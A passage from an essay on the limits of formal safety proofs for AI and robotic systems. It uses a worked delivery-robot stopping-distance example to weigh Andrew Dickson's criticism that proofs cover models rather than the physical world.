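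Andrew Dickson, a critic of such proposals, argued in the same year that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. On this view, nobody can model or measure complicated systems such as human bodies precisely enough for a proof about the model to guarantee much about reality.

Advocates can answer that a model doesn't have to be exact if it covers a wide enough range of possibilities. Suppose a delivery robot has to stop within 1.15 m, and the floor's coefficient of friction may be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8. The stopping distance is

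speed² / (2 × friction × 9.8)

At 3 m/s and a friction of 0.4, the stopping distance is just under 1.15 m. The proof therefore holds for every floor in the range, even if the exact friction is unknown.

The answer works as long as the actual friction stays within the range. On ice with a friction of 0.1, the same robot needs 4.6 m to stop, although the proof contains no mistake. Extending the range to include ice would restore the guarantee but halve the permitted speed to 1.5 m/s. Engineers can measure a warehouse's floors and accept a lower speed where they are unsure. For a system that gives medical advice to millions of people, it is much less clear what the equivalent range would be or how anyone would measure it, so Dickson's criticism is hard to answer in that case.

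Optimization makes the limits of the friction range more important. A policy rewarded for fast deliveries will tend to drive at the full 3 m/s wherever the proof allows it, leaving no safety margin. If the lowest friction is really 0.35, the robot will overshoot by about 16 cm every time it has to stop on the worst floor.
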